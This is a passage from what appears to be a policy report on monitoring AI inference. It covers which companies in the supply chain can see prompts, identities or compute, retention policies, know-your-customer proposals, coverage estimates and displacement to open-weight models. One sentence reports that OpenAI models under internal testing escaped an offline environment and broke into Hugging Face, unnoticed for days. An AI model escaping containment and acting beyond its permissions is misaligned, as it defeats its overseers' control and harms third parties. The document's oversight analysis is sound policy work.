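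Better models could weaken or strengthen the reply. A model that succeeds in 12 runs out of 12 doesn't need repeated attempts, so each success leaves a smaller trace. But AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. Ambitious attackers may therefore use the compute they save to take on harder targets, and the amount of inference they use might not fall at all.

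## Checking what each company in the chain can see

When the paralegal's question about a lease goes from a software firm through Amazon's cloud to Claude, some of the companies involved can read it, while others can only measure the electricity used to answer it. The table shows what each kind of company can normally access. "Yes" under prompts means the company's computers handle the text, not that its staff read it.

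| Company | Prompts and outputs | Identity | Tokens | Chip-hours or power | Can refuse service to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer running its own service | Yes | Account holder | Yes | Both, or chip-hours only | Any account |
| Marketplace that runs the model | Yes | Account holder | Yes | Both | Any account |
| Marketplace that only sends the bill | Usually not | Account holder | Totals for billing | Neither | Any account |
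| Reseller or software firm | Yes | Its own users | Yes | Neither | Its own users |
| Cloud that rents bare machines | No | Renter | No | Both | The renter |
| Owner of the building | No | Tenant | No | Power only | The tenant |

### Companies that handle the text

A developer that serves its own model can see the most. Ansari examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026 and found that all four count the tokens in each request. Anthropic also counts cached tokens and reasoning tokens separately, and its policy lets it slow, suspend or end a customer's access. But the account holder may be a software firm with thousands of users, and then the developer has only the firm's name.

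In a marketplace, the company that runs the model sees the text, and that company may not be the model's developer. Singh (2025) explained on a Microsoft support forum, in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, that when customers use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft stores the prompts and replies for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and OpenAI can't access them. Microsoft could therefore notice a pattern of misuse that OpenAI would miss.

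Amazon usually keeps Bedrock data within its own systems, but Claude's strongest models are an exception. According to an AWS announcement quoted on Hacker News, customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 had to accept 30 days of data retention, and their data then left AWS's security boundary. Anthropic required this so it could look for misuse across many requests.

A reseller usually handles the text too, because its software passes requests along. It also knows its own users better than the developer does. OpenAI's terms depend on this, because they make customers who get reduced monitoring responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. A large bank can probably do that, but a start-up with five employees may have nobody to do it.

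### Companies that see only machines

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses privacy policies and interviews with providers to examine what cloud companies know about the customers who rent their machines. These companies know who pays, which chips each customer rents and for how long. They also measure power use and network traffic, and some measure how busy each chip is. They can't normally inspect a customer's code or data, so they don't know which model is running or what anyone asks it.

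Their measurements can probably distinguish large-scale training from inference. A big training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with the internet, whereas a public AI service constantly exchanges data with its users. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified which of ten types of AI model a job used with 95 per cent accuracy. Most such research uses jobs that the researchers ran themselves on a few types of hardware, so accuracy could be lower in a commercial cloud. Even a 5 per cent error rate would mean 500 wrong labels among 10,000 jobs. The cloud provider also couldn't tell from a correct label of "inference" whether the renter was a hospital or a criminal.

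A cloud provider can cut off a renter completely, but it can't block one particular model, because it doesn't know which model the renter is running.

The owner of the building knows even less. It knows who its tenant is and how much power the building uses, but the tenant may not be the company that uses the chips, as with Fluidstack and Anthropic. Chips draw far more power when working than when idle, but the building's meter measures only the total for thousands of jobs. If the owner cut the power, every model in the building would stop.

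### Why it matters how long the text is kept

Reading each request as it arrives is often not enough to recognise misuse, because a single request may look innocent. Suppose 1 in 10,000 customers doing security work is an attacker, and attackers send a certain kind of request twice as often as defenders do. One such request raises the odds that a customer is an attacker from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. If a customer sends twenty and they are independent, the odds become

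(1 ÷ 10,000) × 2^20 ≈ 105 to 1 in favour of an attacker.

Requests within one job are related, so the real gain would be smaller. But a company that deletes every request immediately and keeps no other record would get no gain.

By default, OpenAI removes API prompts and replies from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them longer. It offers approved customers a zero-retention contract, under which it doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing the request. Google's standard period for abuse monitoring was 90 days in May 2026, with a separate 60-day arrangement for some of the strongest models, according to Ansari.

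Anthropic set a stricter rule for its newest models. It keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days from the six versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos listed in its *Covered Models*, on every platform that offers them. Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the rule among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter.

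Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies' policies in August, when they were furthest apart. In September, Anthropic began letting eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for their own internal business applications. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. In late November, the default was still to retain data for 30 days, and the exception was temporary and didn't cover Mythos.

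Both companies are also building systems that look for patterns without giving their staff access to the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was testing with early customers in August and planned to start rolling out in September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for release in phases from autumn 2026.

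| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who receives a warning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, default | OpenAI, for 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in a form only the customer can decrypt | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only the type and severity |
| Fable and Mythos, default | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |

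Sending the warning to the customer works well if, say, a thief has stolen a bank's login details, but badly if the customer is the one misusing the model. With its system, OpenAI would at least learn that something was wrong and could close the account. Anthropic still applies its real-time filters to all traffic, but its announcement doesn't make clear whether Anthropic would also receive the warnings about longer patterns. Both companies limit zero retention to customers they consider eligible, so they rely more on knowing the customer when they can't keep the text.

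Encrypting data while it is in use could further reduce what the companies see. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or on its way to a machine. A trusted execution environment, a protected area built into chips such as the H100, also hides data from the machine's owner while the chip is working on it. A cloud company that rents out machines with this protection can't look at its customers' data, so customers don't have to rely on its promise not to. None of the four providers Ansari examined offered this protection through its inference service.

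The same technology could also help overseers by letting a customer prove that it is running an approved model without revealing anyone's prompts. Heim and colleagues caution that developers have yet to show that such methods work in commercial use.

Privacy law also limits monitoring, though how much is unclear. Ansari argues that a rule for inspecting individual requests would be legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that nobody has settled whether European data protection law would allow inspection detailed enough to be useful. Sharing the results across borders is even harder. Europe's highest court has struck down two agreements for transferring personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

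### Four jobs for compute providers

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Compute providers would have four jobs:

- As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. Heim and colleagues think current protections probably stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers.
- As record-keepers, they would keep information about who uses how much computing. They already collect most of it for billing.
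- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities, tell training from inference and estimate the computing used. They couldn't check which data or model a customer used without seeing its code.
- As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

Providers would usually keep the records themselves and report to the government only when the law required it or they suspected a violation.

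The proposal depends on the provider being somewhat independent of the customer. Google lacks that independence from its own laboratory, as does Amazon from Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such companies have strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest spot checks, a registry of advanced chips, whistleblower protections and perhaps licences for providers.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the identity check in more detail. A provider would verify a customer's company registration, its directors, and anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would also ask what the computing was for, watch for use that didn't fit the answer, and report high-risk customers to the government.

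Egan and Heim mainly argue that rented computing is easier to control than exported chips. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, but a seller can't take back a chip once it has left the country. They also think the scheme would be cheap, because it would apply only to customers using about as much computing as it took to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of projects were that large in 2023.

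Banking suggests that writing rules is easier than putting them into practice. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but few complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. By 2022, financial institutions were spending about $40.7 billion a year in the United States to prevent financial crime.

### What carries over from training to inference

Both proposals were designed mainly for very large customers. Egan and Heim explicitly leave inference aside. Heim and colleagues discuss large deployments, but their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models. They think the four jobs they propose for compute providers could be useful for those services too. So the proposals fit a cloud that rents machines to a developer much better than they fit Bedrock or OpenAI's API.

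Some checks on training carry over easily to inference. A cloud can record the chip-hours a renter uses for inference just as it does for training. Model services already know who their account holders are, count tokens and can close accounts. Security matters at least as much for inference as for training, because every site that serves a closed model holds a copy of it.

The size threshold used for training doesn't work for inference. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At the 34 per cent utilisation they assume, the chip's 16-bit peak implies about 38,000, but either number limits the check to very few customers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy test cost $168, while training GPT-4 cost about 300,000 times as much. If a government lowered the threshold enough to catch a $168 run, the check would also cover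 a great many ordinary businesses.

Detailed checks also become expensive when a provider has many customers. If each check cost $100, a provider with 10 million accounts would spend $1 billion. And when the account holder is a reseller, the check still doesn't cover the reseller's customers.

Asking customers about their purpose also becomes less useful. A company renting 40,000 chips can explain its project, and the provider can check that explanation against what the chips are doing. But an account that sends thousands of automated requests an hour may be doing legitimate work for hundreds of clients, and its declared purpose, "software development", would be true of a great many customers.

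It is probably better to set the level of checking by the model's abilities than by the customer's size. Anthropic already does this by offering Mythos only to approved partners and Fable, with stronger safeguards, to the general public. A provider could check 1,000 users of a dangerous model thoroughly and leave most of its other customers alone, but this works only for closed models.

Providers could also limit how fast new customers may use a model. According to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest usage tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute in May 2026, and its highest allowed up to 10 million. If every token counted towards the limit, 100 million tokens would take more than two days on the lowest tier and ten minutes on the highest. But customers move up these tiers mainly by spending more, which is weak evidence that they can be trusted.

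### The feasibility taxonomy

Ansari's paper, published in September 2026, assesses twenty ways to govern inference. Six are for monitoring, such as counting tokens or recording which region served a request. Seven are for verification, which produces evidence that others can trust, such as a cryptographic signature on an agent's use of a tool. The other seven are for enforcement, such as output filters, rate limits and suspending customers.

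| Readiness | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Counting tokens |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof that a model ran in a protected area of a chip |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the power used by each request |

The fifteen are "currently deployable" only in the sense that at least one major provider sells or uses the underlying technology, usually for billing, security or customer service. Regulators don't necessarily receive the information and may not be able to trust it. For example, records of where inference ran show the region to which the provider sent a request but don't prove where the chip was.

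The ratings also involve judgement. Ansari assigned them, and a second person independently rated seven of the twenty. The second rater gave the same rating on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two.

Ansari then assesses how well each mechanism would work against different kinds of users. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 are adequate against a user with few resources, 6 against a moderately capable user, and 3 against a user with a state's resources. If a state runs the model itself, none is adequate and only 3 help partly, because most of the mechanisms depend on an honest company running the service.

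Someone who retrains a model can remove its built-in safeguards, but controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or an account suspension, can still work if another company runs the service. The existing tools seem good enough to supervise ordinary customers of cooperative companies, but they offer little protection against a hostile government with its own chips.

### What the law requires

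As of December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China all had laws that affect inference, but those laws put very different duties on the companies in the chain.

| | Law | Proposed | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Reporting child abuse images; export controls; California's SB 53 | Identity checks by clouds; bills in Congress | Keeping prompts to detect misuse; vetting users of the strongest models |
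| European Union | AI Act; data protection law; energy reporting by data centres | Cloud and AI Development Act | Code of practice under the AI Act |
| China | Acting against illegal use; verifying users' identities; assisting state intelligence | A general AI law | Industry safety commitments |

No American federal law requires AI companies in general to monitor inference for dangerous use. The executive order that gave cloud providers a role in reporting large training runs is no longer in force, as Caputo describes. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all foreign customers and report any that train very large models. That rule doesn't seem to have become final. Congress was considering several bills on frontier AI in December but had passed none.

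Federal law covers the content of prompts in one area, child sexual abuse material. OpenAI must report apparent images of it, so the company keeps flagged images for review even for customers with zero retention. The government can also use export powers to restrict inference directly, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it doesn't require them to check each customer.

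In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require a cloud company that rents out chips to look for dangerous inference. Ansari cites Pistillo's argument that the Act also covers AI systems companies use only internally, with narrow exceptions. That would bring more inference under the law than Ord's reading does, but nobody has worked out how a regulator would supervise it. Owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use, which gives governments some information about the buildings but none about the models.

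China puts more responsibility on the companies that serve users. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies serving the public to act against users who break the law, keep records and report to the authorities. Other Chinese rules require providers of synthetic media services to verify users' real identities. Heim and colleagues also point to the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to help with state intelligence work if directed. According to Caputo, a general AI law has circulated in draft since 2023.

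### The privacy objection

People ask AI models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and companies give them trade secrets. A system for finding dangerous requests would have to handle all of this, and a government could later use the same system to find critics or minorities. Governments already make wide use of access to private data held by companies. In 2022 the American government used its intelligence powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, according to Heim and colleagues.

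Egan and Heim reply that their scheme requires no new intrusion, because a cloud provider can use a customer's bills to calculate how much compute it used, without looking at its code or data. This is convincing for training but less so for inference, where an overseer can't tell an attacker from a software engineer by token counts alone. An overseer who started with billing records would therefore soon have reasons to ask for the text itself.

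Another reply is that software can read the conversations, so people need to see only the few it flags. How much privacy this protects depends on the software's error rate. In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, staff who checked every alarm would read the conversations of about 1,100 innocent customers to find one dangerous one. If the error rate were a hundred times lower, they would read those of about 11.

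The new systems from OpenAI and Anthropic can keep the text with the customer. This answers more of the objection, because a government would have to go to each customer for the text instead of collecting it from one company. But these systems are for businesses. An employer may still be able to read an employee's messages even if Anthropic can't, and someone using a chatbot at home doesn't get this protection.

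Heim and colleagues suggest making monitoring more intrusive as the risk rises, with occasional checks for most large customers and continuous monitoring only for the riskiest work. For inference, that would mean collecting little about people who use ordinary models and much more about the relatively few who use the most dangerous ones. These few would lose some privacy, but they would know about the monitoring before they signed up and could choose a weaker model instead.

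## Calculating how much inference a few companies could oversee

The earlier estimates lead to two measures of coverage. Compute-weighted coverage is the share of all capable inference that overseers could observe:

compute-weighted coverage = Σ (channel's share of capable inference × fraction visible there).

Risk-weighted coverage, the kind introduced at the start, replaces each channel's share of inference with its share of dangerous use:

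risk-weighted coverage = Σ (channel's share of dangerous use × fraction visible there).

Ideally, each case of dangerous use would count in proportion to the harm it could cause. Anthropic does something similar with the misuse it finds on its own services, scoring each actor from 0 to 100 based on the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the misuse caused or could have caused.

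Both measures also depend on what "visible" means. Content coverage counts inference whose text an overseer can read, while identity coverage counts any inference where the overseer knows who the customer is.

### An invented case

Suppose a few large providers carry 80 per cent of capable inference and can inspect three-quarters of it. Another 12 per cent runs on rented chips, where the cloud knows only the customer, and 8 per cent runs on private hardware that nobody oversees. Then

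content coverage = 80% × 0.75 = 60%

identity coverage = 80% + 12% = 92%.

Now suppose that half of all dangerous use is on rented chips and private hardware. The providers handle the other half and can inspect three-quarters of it, so content coverage of dangerous use is 37.5 per cent. Identity coverage depends on how much of the half outside the providers is on rented chips. If that half splits 12 to 8 between rented chips and private hardware, as inference does, rented chips account for 30 per cent of all dangerous use and identity coverage is 80 per cent. If all of it is on private hardware, identity coverage is 50 per cent.

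The lower figures assume that half of dangerous use runs on the fifth of inference outside the large providers. This is less extreme than it may sound, because it means an hour of chip time outside those providers is four times as likely to be used dangerously as an hour inside.

These percentages measure how much overseers could read, not how much misuse they would detect. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Both models run on services whose operators can normally read the text, yet in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. According to Uren, criminal hacking looks the same as authorised security testing unless the overseer knows what the user intends. If overseers recognised a fifth of the dangerous use they could read,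 they would catch 7.5 per cent of all dangerous use in the invented case, rather than 37.5 per cent.

### The same calculation with real ranges

In the real calculation, the overseen group is eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. They include all five frontier developers and all five hyperscalers.

The amounts below are in H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. The first two come from earlier estimates. The third, for copies of open-weight models that customers run on hyperscalers' chips, is a guess, because nobody has published a figure. The fourth is for chips owned by Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that these companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, or about 0.8 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. If capable language models use the same share of these chips as of other chips outside the hyperscalers,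 they use 0.1 to 0.4 million.

With the central values, the eight companies could read 49 per cent of capable inference (2.25 million of 4.55 million H100-equivalents) and would know the customer behind 77 per cent. If inference elsewhere is four times as likely to be dangerous, they could read about 24 per cent of dangerous use. The last two columns show how these results change when one input moves from the bottom to the top of its range and the others stay at their central values.

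| Input | Central value | Range | Content coverage, all capable inference | Content coverage, dangerous use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving by frontier developers and their cloud partners | 3 million | 2–4 million | 42% to 54% | 18% to 29% |
| Capable models outside the hyperscalers | 0.8 million | 0.25–1.44 million | 56% to 43% | 32% to 19% |
| Customers' own copies on hyperscalers' chips | 0.5 million | 0.1–1 million | 54% to 45% | 30% to 20% |
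| Capable models in China | 0.25 million | 0.1–0.4 million | 51% to 48% | 26% to 23% |
| Fraction of served text that providers can inspect | 75% | 50–90% | 33% to 59% | 16% to 29% |
| Danger per chip-hour elsewhere, compared with served inference | 4 times | 1–10 times | No effect | 49% to 12% |

The fraction of text that providers can inspect matters most for inference as a whole, but it is hard to measure because customers have different retention contracts and providers have different filters. Ansari found that Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, OpenAI offers a free one that customers call separately, and Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers. A law requiring "output filtering" could therefore have different effects at the three companies.

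The estimate for dangerous use depends far more on the last input than on any other, and that input has the weakest evidence. Better chip counts would hardly improve the estimate. The eight companies can read 3 per cent of dangerous use if every input is at its least favourable value, and 81 per cent if every input is at its most favourable. For all capable inference, the range is 21 to 81 per cent.

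OpenRouter's traffic provides a rough check on the low end. Closed models had 30.9 per cent of that traffic in Tunguz's analysis. If the eight companies served only that share, content coverage would be 23 per cent. The real figure is probably higher, because OpenRouter's customers readily choose cheap models.

Supervising a few more companies would also raise coverage, because businesses that use open-weight models often pay a host to run them. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that Together AI handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month and Fireworks more than 40 trillion a day. The two add up to about 1.6 quadrillion a month, half as many as all of Google's models were processing in mid-2026. If hosts like these run half of the capable inference outside the hyperscalers and can inspect three-quarters of what they run, supervising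 them too would raise content coverage from 49 to 56 per cent and identity coverage from 77 to 86 per cent.

The table leaves out the inference that developers run for themselves, which took another 1 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Adding the midpoint, 1.2 million, raises content coverage to 60 per cent if overseers can see all of this inference and lowers it to 39 per cent if they can see none of it. Developers can read their own models' output but may not be monitoring it. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped from an offline test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for several days. Customer records wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI was running the models itself and not for a customer.

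### When users move to unwatched channels

The calculation so far assumes that people stay where they are. Displacement is the move of users to channels that nobody watches. If a fraction d of the dangerous users on watched channels leaves and total dangerous use stays the same,

new coverage = old coverage × (1 − d).

In the invented case, losing 40 per cent of the dangerous users would reduce content coverage of dangerous use from 37.5 to 22.5 per cent. Closer inspection can therefore lower coverage. Raising the inspected fraction from 75 to 90 per cent would raise coverage to 45 per cent if nobody left. If the change drove away more than a sixth of the dangerous users, coverage would fall below 37.5 per cent.

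Some criminals appear to have moved already. The security company ReliaQuest (2026) reports that criminals on the forums it watches now prefer open-weight models without safeguards. They accept that these models are weaker, but they value the privacy of running them locally, and no provider can cut them off mid-job. Flashpoint, another security company, collected more than 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI in the first half of 2026 and found that open-source tools had become widely available to criminals.

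Both companies sell protection against such attacks, and forum posts show what people discuss, not how much inference they use. Providers' records have the opposite bias. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of cyber misuse cover only Anthropic's models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use others. Of those accounts, 67.3 per cent had used Claude to write malware, so many attackers were still using a monitored service.

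Moving takes some skill. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the expertise needed to run and retrain the largest open-weight models concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects many users to lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards, but raises concerns about determined attackers. One person can also share a modified model with many others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Some models need little modification. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping develop software exploits.

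Changing models through a hosted service is easier still. Vercel (2026) reports that daily traffic to GLM-5.2 on its gateway grew about 50-fold in the two weeks after the model became available. Almost all of those customers were presumably legitimate, but the growth shows how fast software can switch. The government can still supervise somebody who moves to another host if it adds that host to its list, but it can supervise somebody who buys a server only if the seller keeps records.

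Police operations against malware suggest that displacement is common but sets criminals back. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international campaign that has been shutting down criminal services since 2024. Bumblebee, a tool for installing malware, returned within about five months, SystemBC within three and DanaBot within six. Criminals whose tools had disappeared moved to another called Rhadamanthys, until police disrupted that too in November 2025. They lost time rebuilding their methods after each change, and they trusted each other less. The comparison probably makes oversight of AI look more effective than it would be, because police can act against a criminal service again but can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

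Oversight can reduce harm even as coverage falls, because attackers who move to models outside it may succeed less often. Suppose 100 attackers each succeed once a year with a closed model. If oversight leads 40 of them to switch to an open-weight model and they succeed half as often, the total falls from 100 successes a year to 80. A government that looked only at coverage would wrongly conclude that the policy had made things worse.

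### Is a few companies' oversight enough?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) argues that a concentrated supply chain makes AI computing unusually easy to govern. The 77 per cent identity coverage above supports this optimistic view. Egan and Heim suggest that, beyond identifying customers, a provider could check whether they meet safety and security standards before granting them access to large amounts of computing. A government could attach similar conditions to the strongest closed models.

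Knowing the customer is much less useful when the customer looks ordinary. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses whether clouds could look for unusual amounts of inference instead. That would work only for misuse that benefits from a lot of inference, and according to the paper, even this probably wouldn't stand out. The earlier estimate of 56 H100-hours for a single intrusion supports that view. Heim and colleagues think international cooperation will be crucial for effective oversight by compute providers. The eight companies are all American, so other governments would depend on the US government for much of what they learned.

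A more modest view is that oversight of a few companies covers only the newest abilities, and only until open-weight models catch up. AISI calls this interval preparation time. Suppose it lasts six months, which is within AISI's range for hacking. During that time nobody can use the ability outside the closed providers without stealing a model, so content coverage is 75 per cent. Afterwards it drops to the central estimate of 24 per cent. If dangerous use stays constant, coverage averages 37 per cent over the first two years. The average would be 33 per cent if the interval lasted four months, and 50 per cent if it lasted a year.

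People disagree about how much those months matter. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it warned that the effects could be severe if such abilities spread to careless or hostile users. About five months later, the open-weight GLM-5.3 reached a similar level. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes his own earlier argument that little had changed a month after GLM-5.3's release, so the world would probably have coped with an open-weight Mythos in April.

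A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for a period of expensive, hurried repairs. Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In Epoch AI's test with GLM-5.3, for example, an attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious website.

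Neither side can know what would have happened if everyone had had Mythos in April. But the software repair work in October suggests that starting earlier was valuable, provided defenders had access to the closed models and used the time.

Uren goes further and calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren argues that the hacker who broke into 14 companies could now do the same with a model running on his own computer, so governments should focus on better security. This argument is persuasive for routine hacking but less so for the hardest attacks, since GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a simulated intrusion that Mythos Preview had completed. The hacker also chose two closed models when open-weight ones were available, which suggests that a lot of misuse still happens on monitored services because they are convenient.

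The argument that oversight misses the use that matters is strongest for governments and other organisations with their own chips, because nearly all of the tools Ansari assesses depend on an honest company running the service. Oversight also misses networks that split one request among many strangers' machines. Ansari notes that these machines may be in several countries and that no single operator has to hold the whole request. A model running on a machine with no outside connection can be controlled only through the supply of chips.

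The evidence suggests that how much overseeing a few companies would help depends on who is misusing the model. Oversight could reach most careless or moderately skilled users, at least while closed models are clearly better than open ones. It could delay determined criminals by some months. It would do very little about a hostile state beyond keeping it from the newest American models.

### Too much power in too few hands

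The concentration that makes oversight possible also gives the overseers a great deal of power. In the central estimate, eight companies could refuse service to the customers behind 77 per cent of capable inference, and one government could order them to.

The June order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how quickly this can happen. According to Anthropic's statement, reprinted in Willison (2026), the order reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, gave no details of the security concern and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by late that evening the company was switching both models off. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, according to a message from Anthropic quoted by Willison. Customers who had built products on either model had no say in these decisions.

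In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that "good intentions are not a governance system" and that democracies rightly distrust concentrated power, whoever holds it. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) worry more about AI companies' wealth and political influence than about their data centers. An oversight scheme could add to that influence by making a few companies the government's permanent partners in deciding who may use AI.

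Supporters of oversight can reply that it doesn't create this power, because these companies already hold it. Anthropic can already suspend customers, and the June order used existing export powers. This is a good reply, but a monitoring scheme would also give the government information it doesn't have now. A law could limit how this power is used by requiring the government to give reasons, setting time limits and letting customers appeal to a court, but these limits help only if courts and legislatures enforce them. According to Ansari, Sastry and colleagues support using compute as a lever only with careful safeguards against lost privacy and concentrated power.

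Oversight could also protect large companies from competition. If monitoring costs $10 million a year, it would take 0.02 per cent of revenue from a company earning $50 billion and 20 per cent from one earning $50 million. Brookings argues that AI's benefits won't spread if a handful of companies control the bottlenecks, and wants policy to prevent bottlenecks instead of relying on them.

The government could reduce this problem by basing duties on how dangerous a model is, so that a small company serving an ordinary model would have little to do. It could also pay for shared monitoring tools. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* proposes more competition among compute providers and a more level playing field for companies that build models and applications. Those goals are compatible with oversight. Spreading the same inference across 80 companies instead of eight wouldn't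 reduce coverage if all 80 followed the rules, but checking that they did would take far more work.

Displacement makes the conflict harder to avoid, because each time dangerous users move to open-weight models, a government that relies on a few companies has another reason to restrict those models. A ban would remove some of the closed providers' main competitors, but not all the large companies want one. Perrigo reports that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the American government not to ban open-weight models, and that OpenAI and Google added their names later. Anthropic did not sign. Several of the signatories sell the chips or rent out the machines that run open-weight models, so opposing a ban also helps their business.
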